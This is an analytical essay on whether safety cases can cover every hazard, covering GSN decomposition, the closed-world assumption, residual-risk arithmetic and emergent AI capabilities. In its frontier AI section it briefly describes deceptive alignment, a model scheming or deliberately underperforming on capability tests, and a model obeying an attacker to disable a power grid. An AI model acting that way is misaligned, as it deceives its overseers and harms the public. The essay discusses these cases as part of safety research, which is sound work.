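# Can a safety case for advanced AI cover every hazard? Complete claim decomposition when capabilities are emergent and open-ended

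## How a safety case splits one claim into many

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, cars, medical devices, oil platforms and military equipment. Typically the developer or operator writes the case, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a decision-maker uses the result to decide whether the system may go into service. Since about 2024, academics, governments and AI developers have been working out how to write safety cases for the most capable AI models.

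No single test can settle whether a reactor or a signalling system is safe, so a safety case divides the claim of safety into smaller sub-claims that together should be enough to establish it. The author repeats this step, called decomposition, until each sub-claim is small enough for an inspection report or a calculation to support. One common way to divide the claim, hazard-directed decomposition, starts from a list of hazards (potential sources of harm) and makes one sub-claim for each.

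Safety cases grew out of disasters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Under the older system, an operator showed safety by obeying the regulator's rules, such as construction codes. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes a shift of responsibility to the operator, who now has to produce the argument for safety. Tim Kelly, of the University of York, says this argument should be clear, complete and able to withstand challenge, and should conclude that the system is "acceptably safe" within a stated context. He asks only for acceptable safety because nobody can achieve absolute safety, and he requires a context because almost anything, even a house brick, is dangerous if used the wrong way.

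Kelly complained that real safety cases often left out the argument, and wrote that a company could have a document titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case. He had reviewed cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) and almost no explanation of how they related to the safety objectives.

### The parts of a GSN diagram

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. Researchers at York devised it in the early 1990s, and by Kelly's account engineers had used it for the Eurofighter's avionics, the Jubilee Line extension in London and Swedish air traffic control. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which users of the notation maintain through the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association.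 GSN has six core elements.

| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | "System X can tolerate single component failures" |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards" |
| Solution | A pointer to an item of evidence | A fault tree for one hazard |
| Context | Information that fixes the meaning or scope of a goal or strategy | "All identified system hazards" |
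| Assumption | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | "All credible hazards have been identified" |
| Justification | A reason for using a particular goal or strategy | An industry standard permits the approach |

Two kinds of arrow join these elements. One links a goal or strategy to the context, assumptions and justifications that qualify it. The other runs from a goal down to whatever supports it. If goals G2 and G3 sit under G1, the author is asserting that the truth of G2 and G3 is enough to establish G1. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

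Strategies matter less to the argument than newcomers tend to expect. A strategy only explains a step already present in the goals, so an author should be able to delete every strategy from a diagram without breaking the chain of claims. The Working Group compares a strategy to the note "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra. A strategy can also omit a condition that its step depends on, just as this note omits the condition that y is not zero.

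Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which came from the British consultancy Adelard, is closely related to GSN. Its claims correspond to GSN's goals and its evidence to GSN's solutions. Its arguments are the justifications that link particular claims to their support, roughly what GSN calls strategies, whereas GSN users call the whole hierarchy of claims an argument. Both notations draw a good deal on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s studied arguments that make a conclusion probable without proving it. Hawkins notes that most safety arguments are of this kind.

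### The factory press

Kelly also gave a six-step method for building a diagram from the top down. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group illustrates it with an automated press in a fictional factory.

1. *Identify the goal.* The top goal reads "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant".
2. *Define the basis on which it stands.* Three context elements point to documents on the press's design, its operation and the plant. Nothing defines "acceptably safe".
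3. *Identify a strategy.* The example has two. One is "Argument by addressing all identified operating hazards", and the other argues from compliance with all applicable safety standards and regulations.
4. *Define the basis of the strategy.* A context element labelled C4 holds the list of identified operating hazards. Another, C5, holds the list of standards.
5. *Elaborate the strategy.* Each entry on a list becomes a goal. C4 gives three: that the design sufficiently mitigates the hazard of the operator's hands being caught by the plunger, of hands being caught by the drive machinery, and of the upper body being caught by the drive machinery. C5 gives three more, one for each standard or set of regulations.
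6. *Identify the solution.* Where a goal is simple enough, the author attaches evidence. Under the hazard of hands in the drive machinery, for instance, comes a claim that a safety cage surrounds the belts, and that line ends in an inspection report. Any goal that is still too large goes back to step 1.

The whole hazard strand depends on the list of hazards in C4. Once that list exists, someone with no knowledge of presses could write out the goals. All three hazards concern an operator caught in the machine, but presses are also loud, and tooling can break and fly. If noise or flying metal should be on the list and is missing, the diagram still looks complete. It would be unfair to fault a teaching example for this when it is described as partially developed. The second strand also depends on a list, though it could pick up some of what the first misses, since regulators write rules about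 dangers they have met elsewhere.

The Working Group deliberately leaves "acceptably safe" in the top goal undefined, so that the supporting argument determines what "safe" means. Read strictly, this makes the step from the sub-goals to the top goal trivial, because "acceptably safe" would just mean that the press satisfies the sub-goals. A worker at the plant would mean something wider by the phrase. Hawkins is more careful in his own example, an insulin infusion pump. He defines "adequately safe" at the outset as having reduced all hazards "as low as reasonably practicable", a test in British safety law usually shortened to ALARP. His hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and the first level of the argument has a goal for each.

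Hawkins also says a finished case has to show that the developers have identified all the hazards and that they have sufficiently reduced the risk from each. The three hazard goals for the press address only the second requirement. Elsewhere in the GSN standard, one fragment treats "All credible hazards have been identified" as an assumption, so the author doesn't have to support it. Another makes "All relevant hazards are identified" a goal, next to a goal about meeting the requirements for those hazards, so it needs evidence. The press example includes neither an assumption nor a goal of this kind, and C4 just points to the hazards that somebody identified. The Working Group remarks that the example offers no justification for its strategies and that an author who expects doubts should add one.

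### Splitting by hazard and splitting by part

An author can also divide the system instead of its hazards. In the GSN standard's simplest illustration, the top goal is "System is SAFE", and the three goals beneath it are that sub-systems A, B and C are each safe. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls this "divide and conquer" and says that meeting all the smaller goals would be enough to meet the top one.

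A list of parts is often easier to trust than a list of hazards, because engineers built the parts and have drawings of them. The difficulty is then in how the parts interact. *Safety Case Patterns*, a short 1998 paper by Kelly and McDermid, addresses this in a version that divides a system by its functions. It places one goal for each safety-related function under "System X is safe", and then requires a further claim that either the functions are independent or their interactions are not hazardous. The A, B and C illustration has no such extra goal.

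The same paper describes hazard-directed breakdown as another of the fundamental divide-and-conquer approaches. It aimed to collect argument structures that had worked, so that engineers could reuse them knowingly instead of copying paragraphs from old reports. Kelly's doctoral thesis, finished at York in the same year, contained a full catalogue of such structures. Denney and Pai (2015), in *Safety Case Patterns*, a NASA report, list its contents, with the hazard-directed argument first and functional decomposition next. Another entry sorts hazards by level of risk into intolerable, tolerable and negligible, and argues for each class separately. Kelly and McDermid reproduce that entry in full and warn that the three classes must cover every possible level of risk. This prevents gaps between the classes, but the hazards being sorted still come from a log of those already identified.

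Later authors extended the catalogue. Rob Weaver's 2003 York thesis applied the approach to the ways software contributes to system hazards, and further sets followed for adaptive control software and medical devices. The Safety Critical Systems Club now keeps many of these patterns in one online collection and notes that some need updating. Denney and Pai added patterns, including one that turns a hazard table into an argument. The argument goes from each hazard to its component hazards and causes, then to the measures against them, and finally to requirements that somebody can check. It has exactly as many top-level claims as the table has top-level hazards. Denney and Pai also describe an algorithm that fills in patterns from tables of data, which saves labour and prevents clerical errors. It also makes the dependence on the table explicit, since the argument has no claim for a hazard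 missing from the table.

A safety case can be accepted even though it omits the worst hazards. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for Nimrod XV230, an aircraft it lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, found that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and concluded, in a passage Hawkins quotes, that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss. He blamed a lack of skill and care, so the accident is weak evidence about what a careful team would miss.

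### Safety cases for frontier AI

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their developers had mostly managed severe risks through safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that list dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do when a model reaches them. A capability here is something a system can do when well prompted and equipped, even if it tends not to do it in ordinary use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed adding a safety case for each system. The developer would have to show that it had followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, which includes defending the choice of capability thresholds.

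Their sketch uses an inability argument: the system is safe because it lacks a capability needed to cause severe harm. The first step is to claim that the system would need at least one of certain capabilities to cause the harm, whether it acted itself or a person used it. The second is to present test results meant to show that it has none of them. This approach is attractive because it doesn't rely on the system behaving well or on safeguards working. For example, a model that cannot help design a pathogen would not help an attacker do so even if someone removed its refusals.

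Buhl and colleagues imagine a trillion-parameter model that anyone can use with a free online account. The objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. To support this objective, they divide the inability claim into capability "red lines", levels of dangerous capability that the system must not reach, and call for evidence that it crosses none of them. The evidence would include a report on how the developer identified the risks, consultation with experts on where the lines belong, capability tests, and attempts by outside testers to get the system past the lines. The sketch also includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts) and for a certain amount of further training. Once the system has used up that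 margin, the developer must write a new case.

This argument has the same structure as the one for the press, with the red lines in place of C4. But the press's designers were listing the ways one machine in one plant could hurt its operator, while the AI developer has to list every capability that could lead to mass death across all the uses the public might find for a general-purpose system. The one-in-ten-million limit applies to the total risk, so the risk from any route missing from the list counts toward it too. Buhl and colleagues call it "virtually impossible to assess all possible risk scenarios individually" for systems in such open use, and they name the choice of capabilities and thresholds as a core challenge for inability arguments. They present their sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that a case built this way would be sound or sufficient, even for near-term systems.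 They also expected that, as models cross the thresholds, inability arguments would be replaced by arguments that safeguards contain a dangerous capability or that the system can be trusted with it.

Developers and governments had also begun to plan for safety cases. Anthropic included "affirmative cases" in its outline of policies for a higher level of model capability, and one of Google DeepMind's levels of deployment safeguard was a safety case checked by a team trying to break it. The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, set up a research programme on safety cases. In 2024 it judged that current models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were enough for those risks. It thought a full safety case for much more advanced models was not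 yet possible. It planned to write detailed partial sketches instead, partly because, it said, holes are easier to find in a detailed sketch than in a high-level argument. It started work on the sketches with two leading AI companies and with research groups including Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

A reviewer can check the sub-claims one at a time, for example by inspecting a safety cage or rerunning a capability test. No such check covers the remaining step, from "every listed hazard is handled" to "the system is safe", so that step needs a separate justification.

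## What it takes for a list of sub-claims to be complete

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the hazard strand of the press argument runs like this:

1. The design sufficiently mitigates the hazard of the plunger trapping the operator's hands.
2. The design sufficiently mitigates the hazard of the drive machinery trapping the operator's hands.
3. The design sufficiently mitigates the hazard of the drive machinery trapping the operator's upper body.
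4. Therefore the press is acceptably safe to operate in the plant.

All three premises could be true and the conclusion false. A tool might break, for instance, and a fragment might hit somebody across the room. The argument needs another premise: these three hazards are all the operating hazards of the press. (It also needs a definition on which a machine is acceptably safe once its designers have sufficiently mitigated every hazard, but most readers would grant that.)

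Sub-claims are complete when the larger claim cannot be false while all of them are true. Reviewers can check this with a test from *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015). They imagine a situation in which the larger claim is false, then look for a sub-claim that rules it out. None of the three hazard claims rules out the flying fragment. Only the added premise does, and that premise is false if the press can throw fragments.

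John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, adds the missing premise to another example from the GSN standard, an unspecified control system with hazards H1, H2 and H3. The sub-claims are that the design eliminates H1, that the probability of H2 is below one in a million per year, and that the probability of H3 is below one in a thousand per year. Rushby adds the assumption "The only system hazards are H1, H2, and H3" and supports it by describing the hazard analysis and explaining why the method should find every hazard. He points out that this version still ignores combinations of hazards. Two hazards that are tolerable on their own might cause an accident together, so a complete list of hazards isn't enough to make the sub-claims exhaustive.

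### The closed-world assumption

Someone who finds no entry in an airline's database for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse will conclude that the flight doesn't go there, even though the database doesn't say so explicitly. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) called the rule behind this inference the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement that can't be proved from the database as false.

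His example has four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The database has four entries: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Who does not teach B? In ordinary logic the database supports no answer, because the lack of an entry for c and B leaves the matter unknown. Under the closed-world assumption the answer is c and d. The definition is short. For each simple statement P that does not follow from the database DB, add its negation, and then answer questions from the enlarged set:

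DB ∪ {not-P : P does not follow from DB}

Here that means adding eight negative statements to the four positive ones. The rule is useful because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, and nobody wants to store them all. But Reiter states that it presumes total knowledge of the domain, so a school that didn't know whether a teaches C couldn't use it. He thought most applications met this condition.

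*Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an AI textbook, gives the principle in a form that fits hazards even better. It assumes that the rules in a database with a given conclusion cover every case in which that conclusion is true. Suppose a database has three rules for when a press injures someone: the plunger traps a hand, the drive traps a hand, or the drive traps an upper body. Under the assumption, if none of these happens, the press injures nobody. Anyone who treats a hazard list as complete is making this inference.

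Reiter's condition is much easier to meet for flights than for hazards. An airline creates flights by scheduling them, so its list matches the facts apart from clerical errors. Engineers have to discover hazards, and a press can injure people in ways that nobody wrote down.

A conclusion that rests on a closed list can also fail when the list grows. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* contrasts it with deduction, whose conclusions new information cannot undo. In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, the log listed three hazards until experience with earlier pumps revealed a fourth, allergic reactions to the materials. The pump had not changed, but controlling the three original hazards no longer supported the claim that it was adequately safe. The developers had to add a fourth goal and find evidence for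 it.

Reiter also found that the rule can produce a contradiction. If a database holds only the statement "P or Q", neither P nor Q follows from it, so the rule adds both not-P and not-Q, which together contradict the original entry. He proved that this cannot happen in Horn databases, a large class that excludes such either-or entries. But safety engineers do encounter either-or knowledge. After a near miss on the press, investigators might know that the clutch or the brake had failed but not which. If the hazard log records only confirmed faults, a reader who takes it as complete will conclude that neither failed.

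### How a GSN diagram can hide the premise

In the press diagram, the list of hazards sits in the context element C4, which reads in full "All identified operating hazards". The GSN standard requires a goal to be a complete proposition, but it calls for a noun phrase when a context element refers to a document. A noun phrase is neither true nor false, so a reviewer has nothing to dispute. The strategy is to address all *identified* hazards, but the top goal is about whether the press is safe, which isn't limited to the hazards that were identified.

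Readers also disagree about what a context element means. Rushby reports that Patrick Graydon, a NASA researcher, distinguished three interpretations of it, as a claim about the system, additional information, or a definition of a term. Graydon recommends treating it as a definition. C4 is then shorthand for a list of three items and leaves open whether there are others. If C4 is instead a claim that the list is complete, it has no supporting argument, and Rushby would rewrite it as an assumption.

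The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives a similar mistake as an example of bad practice, in which "System has no common mode failures" appears in a context element. It recommends making the statement an assumption instead. A reviewer can then see the statement and object to it, but the author would have to supply evidence only if it were a goal.

### Completeness, validity, coverage and confidence

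A safety case can do well on validity, coverage or confidence and still rest on an incomplete list.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Once the author adds the completeness premise and deals with combinations, the press argument is valid even if the list contains only one hazard. The omissions make the argument unsound, because the completeness premise is false. Rushby notes that software can now routinely check logical problems with millions of terms, but it can't detect a false premise. Only people who know about presses can judge whether the list is complete.

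Coverage is the share of a system's hazards that are on the list. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says reviewers should check coverage, and gives the example of a conclusion about all hazards with evidence for only some of the known ones. A reviewer can find that problem by comparing the evidence with the hazard log. Checking whether the log itself is complete is much harder, because nobody can count the hazards that nobody has found. The insulin pump's log turned out to cover at most three hazards in four. A list with 19 of a system's 20 hazards has 95% coverage, but the missing hazard may account for most of the risk.

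Hawkins deals with the possibility of an incomplete hazard log partly through a separate "confidence argument", where confidence means how strongly somebody believes a claim, given the evidence. The evidence is entirely about how the team made the log: the developers defined a rigorous process for identifying hazards, qualified people followed it, and others reviewed the result thoroughly. A good process makes a complete log more likely, but a team can have excellent reasons for confidence and still have missed the worst hazard. Hawkins also adds a reporting system for hazards that appear only once patients are using the pump.

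### Should every step be deductive?

Rushby argues that every step from sub-claims to a larger claim should be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim must be true. Researchers in the York tradition, which draws on Toulmin, accept inductive steps, in which true sub-claims only make the claim probable. Toulmin gives the example that scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Peterson is a Swede, so almost certainly Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. The GSN standard includes both views. Its definition of the notation treats sub-goals as sufficient for the goal above them, but its advice to reviewers describes assurance arguments as "generally inductive".

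Rushby doesn't believe anyone can prove a system safe. He separates reasoning steps, which go from sub-claims to a claim, from evidential steps, which go from evidence such as a test report to a sub-claim. Evidential steps are always inductive. Reviewers weigh the evidence, and once it passes some threshold they treat the sub-claim as settled and use logic to derive the claim from its sub-claims. Doubt about whether a hazard is missing therefore belongs in the evidential step that supports "The only system hazards are H1, H2, and H3".

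Rushby's main argument is that when sub-claims only suggest a claim, nobody can estimate how much doubt the step carries. Presumably a further premise, *a*, would turn the suggestion into a proof, and if nobody can imagine such a premise, the step is fallacious. If the safety case's author knew anything about *a*, leaving it out would be irresponsible. Rushby infers that the author knows nothing about *a* and so can't judge how much doubt its absence leaves.

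Rushby also favors deductive steps for practical reasons. Reviewers can check them one at a time. With inductive steps, authors tend to add more and more supporting claims and cannot tell when they have enough. He cites a study by Greenwell and colleagues, who found fallacies in all three published cases they examined, with different reviewers catching different errors. Rushby expects that deductive steps would make such errors rarer and easier to find. This is plausible, but none of the three cases was deductive, so the study does not compare the two approaches.

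Adelard, the consultancy behind Claims-Arguments-Evidence, has a catalogue of standard argument steps. According to Rushby, it borrows from Toulmin but attaches a "side-warrant" to each decomposition, a condition under which the sub-claims together imply the claim. For example, an author might argue that an aircraft system is safe on the ground, in the air and in transition between them. The side-warrant then has to establish that there are no other modes. Rushby was surprised that the catalogue had no entry for decomposition by hazard, which is one of the most common kinds. In the press example, the side-warrant would include the missing premise.

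A well-known problem in the philosophy of science counts against deductive steps. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless something rigid encases it, somebody is hammering one end flat, or any of endless other exceptions applies. Carl Hempel thought this was a real problem for scientific laws, though other philosophers disagree. Safety arguments face the same problem, because no justification can exclude a hazard that nobody has thought of. Authors could respond by labelling every step inductive, but Rushby argues that this gains nothing if nobody can estimate the unknowns. He says that authors who label a step deductive tell reviewers "this is where we make our stand" and give them something definite to attack, though he concedes that doing so is philosophically "hubris".

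The claim that nobody can estimate the gap seems too strong. A reviewer may be able to estimate how likely it is that a hazard is missing without knowing what that hazard is. For example, a manufacturer that discovered a new hazard after launch in each of its last five products can reasonably expect another in the sixth. Rushby's own method also depends on this kind of estimate, because a reviewer who weighs a hazard analysis against a threshold is judging how likely it is that the list has left something out. Deductive steps therefore move the doubt to a single labelled place without reducing it. That is still an improvement on the press diagram, where a reviewer could easily overlook the doubt.

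Hawkins and Rushby would ask a developer for much the same evidence about the hazard analysis, but they differ in what happens when that evidence is weak. If completeness is a premise, as Rushby wants, the top claim no longer follows. If completeness is addressed in a linked confidence argument, the main diagram doesn't change, and the reader has to follow the link to find the problem.

### The arithmetic of the residual class

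The residual class is everything harmful that the listed hazards do not cover. Let P(H₁), P(H₂) and P(H₃) be the yearly probabilities of severe harm through each of three listed hazards, and let P(R) be the probability of severe harm by any route that isn't on the list. All severe harm comes about in one of these ways, so

P(severe harm) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + P(H₃) + P(R)

The sign is "at most" and not "equals" because one accident can involve two hazards, and the sum would then count it twice.

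Suppose, using invented numbers, that each listed hazard has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year and the residual class has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year. The table shows how the total changes with different kinds of work, with every figure per 100,000 per year.

| Change | Three listed hazards | Residual class | Upper limit on total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Halve each listed hazard | 1.5 | 10 | 11.5 |
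| Cut each listed hazard to a tenth | 0.3 | 10 | 10.3 |
| Eliminate the listed hazards | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Halve the residual class | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Eliminating all three listed hazards, which might take years of engineering, lowers the limit by less than a quarter, while halving the residual class lowers it by more than a third. The real probability of severe harm can't fall below 10 while the residual class stays at 10, because everything in that class is severe harm. A team that treats its list as complete sets the residual to zero and reports a limit of 3.

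Finding a hazard does not by itself reduce the risk. If the team discovers a fourth hazard that makes up 6 of the residual 10, the listed total rises from 3 to 9 and the residual falls to 4, so the overall limit stays at 13. If engineers then reduce the new hazard from 6 to 1, the overall limit drops to 8. Someone who looked only at the listed hazards would see their total go up from 3 to 4 and might think the system had become more dangerous.

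The same arithmetic shows how much confidence a list needs. Severe harm by an unlisted route is possible only if the list is incomplete, so

P(R) = P(list is incomplete) × P(severe harm by an unlisted route, given that it is incomplete)

Buhl and colleagues' sketch for frontier AI set a limit of one in ten million a year. Suppose that a developer is 99% sure its list is complete, and that if it isn't, the chance of severe harm by an unlisted route is 1 in 1,000 a year. The residual risk is then 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the limit. With these invented figures, the developer would have to be at least 99.99% sure of its list to meet the limit, and at exactly 99.99% the listed hazards would have to contribute no risk. A 99% threshold is far too low for a target this strict, though reviewers in many fields would accept it for calling a premise settled. The inequality doesn't give a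 value for P(R), so someone has to estimate it, for instance from how often past hazard analyses have missed things.

### A frontier AI argument with two hazards

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on safety engineering to question how AI researchers choose the hazards in their safety cases. They write that safety engineers usually set out the system's scope and context first, then identify hazards and hazardous events (events that can cause harm), and keep revising the results for as long as the system exists. Much of the frontier AI literature, they write, starts instead with dangerous capabilities and catastrophic outcomes. One influential framework, by Clymer and colleagues, defines catastrophic outcomes as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

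The three York researchers find this inconsistent. They ask when goal misspecification, where developers give a system the wrong objective, becomes a hazardous event. They question whether it has to cause billions of dollars of damage, whether the system has to be superintelligent and deliberately scheming, and who decides. They also object that many of these cases treat a model as safe because its developer could find no problem with it at deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes fail to crash.

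Some of this is a disagreement about scope. A developer may limit its top claim to catastrophes, in which case the list has no gap if it omits sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users), which Feakins and colleagues mention as a neglected source of harm. Their question about goal misspecification is harder to answer. If a hazard belongs on the list only when its consequences are large enough, the team has to forecast those consequences before drawing up the list, and a bad forecast removes a hazard without anyone noticing. The complaint about testing concerns completeness directly. Clean test results are evidence about the problems the tests could have revealed, and a developer who infers that there are no others has made the closed-world assumption.

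Feakins and colleagues then draw their own GSN argument. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and it addresses two hazardous events. The first is "CBRN capabilities", the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is "Deceptive Alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training and testing but has different ones. For each event, the argument lists controls for development, deployment and post-deployment, with evidence from published research. Feakins and colleagues offer the argument as an illustration, describe the two events as "two of many", and say that building such a diagram should help developers notice gaps.

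Applying Rushby's test quickly produces a counterexample. A model could deceive nobody and know nothing useful about weapons, but openly follow an attacker's instructions and shut down a country's power grid. Both branches of the argument could be true, and the result would still be a catastrophe. Adding the premise that the two branches cover the only hazardous events would make the argument valid, but Feakins and colleagues themselves say there are many more.

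To turn the illustration into a full case, a developer would have to add a branch for each of the other hazardous events and a goal stating that the list is complete, with evidence of how the team compiled it. The case would also have to address combinations of hazards. A deceptively aligned model might deliberately do badly on tests of its weapons knowledge, so the evidence in the CBRN branch is reliable only if the argument in the deceptive alignment branch is sound. The top goal would also have to specify a tolerable level of risk, because its current wording allows no residual risk.

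The paper uses "residual risk" in the standard engineering sense of what remains of a known hazard after controls. In its example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1% by training a model to reason about safety rules before answering, and the developer might then formally accept the remaining risk. Because that risk comes from a hazard on the list, a developer could document every residual risk in its log and still have no estimate for the residual class.

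A developer who can't supply the missing pieces could instead narrow the top goal to the claim that the two branches support, which is that neither CBRN capabilities nor deceptive alignment in this system will lead to a catastrophe. A regulator deciding whether to approve the system for use would then know that the argument doesn't cover attacks on power grids or anything else not on the list, and that someone else would have to address them.

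## What "emergent" and "open-ended" mean for AI capabilities

The York researchers chose to include only two hazardous events in their diagram. Listing every hazardous event would be harder, because AI models gain capabilities that their developers neither planned nor predicted. Researchers call many of these capabilities "emergent", but use the word in two senses. They also call AI systems "open-ended", which means something different. Each idea could undermine a different premise of a safety case.

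A capability is *emergent with scale* if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. An early example was arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of simple sums, while a version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored clearly above chance. This kind of emergence threatens the premise that a team can write its list of hazards in advance, because a list based on today's model will leave out any danger that only next year's larger model poses.

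A *system-level property* arises from how parts interact, so examining the parts one at a time won't reveal it. A traffic jam, for example, can form even when every car works perfectly. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, holds that safety is such a property, and AI agents that are each harmless alone may likewise be unsafe together. This casts doubt on the premise that claims about the parts add up to a claim about the whole. A system-level property doesn't have to be new or surprising, as traffic jams show.

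A system is *open-ended* if its possible capabilities and uses are not fixed when somebody writes the argument. The factory press will do the same job in ten years, but a customer can give a language model a web browser, train it further on company records, or set it to work alongside other models. A list of hazards that is complete when the author signs it might therefore be incomplete a month later, which threatens the premise that the list stays complete.

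The shared vocabulary goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, describes how AI researchers took their definition from Anderson's essay. They still switch between meanings of the word. Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford, who led the best-known critique of emergence with scale, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that he saw no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments compared models of different sizes and did not examine how any system's parts interact, so they are evidence only about emergence with scale.

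### How smooth progress can look sudden

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the usual definition of emergence with scale and collected dozens of examples. In each example, as training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) increases, test scores stay near the level of random guessing and then climb steeply. On a set of exams in 57 subjects, for instance, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

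One of their examples should worry anyone who relies on an inability argument. GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers reasonably suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of broadly the same type with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the major redesign they had proposed.

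Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute such jumps mainly to how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake makes the result wrong. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability *p* to the power *n*. The table shows six hypothetical models, each making half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

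| Model | One step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 88% | 53% |
| 6 | 99.375% | 94% | 73% |

Progress on single steps is gradual. On the fifty-step task, though, the first two models look incapable, and a tester who gave model 2 a hundred attempts would probably see no successes. Model 5 completes the same task more than half the time, and the only change in between was the same steady halving of errors.

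Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the same arithmetic applies to them. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model with *N* parameters gets a token right with probability exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), where *c* is a positive constant and α a negative one. This probability rises smoothly toward 1 as *N* grows. The chance of getting *L* tokens right is then roughly that probability to the power *L*. They acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent, but their curves resemble the published ones.

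They tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they marked each answer right or wrong, the ability seemed to appear abruptly for answers four or five digits long. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, the improvement was smooth. By adding test questions, they also found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance, at rates too low for a short test to detect. They then reviewed the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% had appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

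Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more and more probability to the right answers while their test scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because it gave no way to predict the scale at which a score would rise sharply.

Other researchers found sharp changes that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two exam benchmarks, continuous scores, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer, also began to improve only after the model's pre-training loss, a measure of its error at predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes breaks that occur together in several continuous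 measures, such as word length and vocabulary. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only with a minimum number of layers. This last result is hard to explain as a scoring effect, but it covers a single problem that may not resemble the tasks that worry safety teams.

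The choice of score probably explains most of the famous examples, but not every sharp change. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability that looks sudden on a coarse score and gradual on a finer one should still count as emergent. A safety team can leave that question open. An attacker who needs fifty steps to shut down a power grid may achieve little by completing forty-nine, so the all-or-nothing score often tracks harm better. The finer score is useful for early warning. A developer who knew the task had fifty steps could have forecast model 5's performance by measuring single-step errors in models 1 and 2 and assuming that errors would keep halving.

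### Forecasting capabilities before training

Forecasts of this sort improved in 2025 and 2026. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives a formula that predicts accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from the compute budget for pre-training, the main training run. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a second input, the amount of text in the model's prompt. Its formula held over a thousandfold range of training compute and a ten-thousandfold range of text length.

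*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) considers a messier and probably more realistic case, in which some abilities improve steadily as models grow, others level off, and some get worse. No simple formula fits all of these patterns, so the paper trains a neural network to extrapolate from a model's past accuracy and its errors on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on tasks and model families that weren't in its training data.

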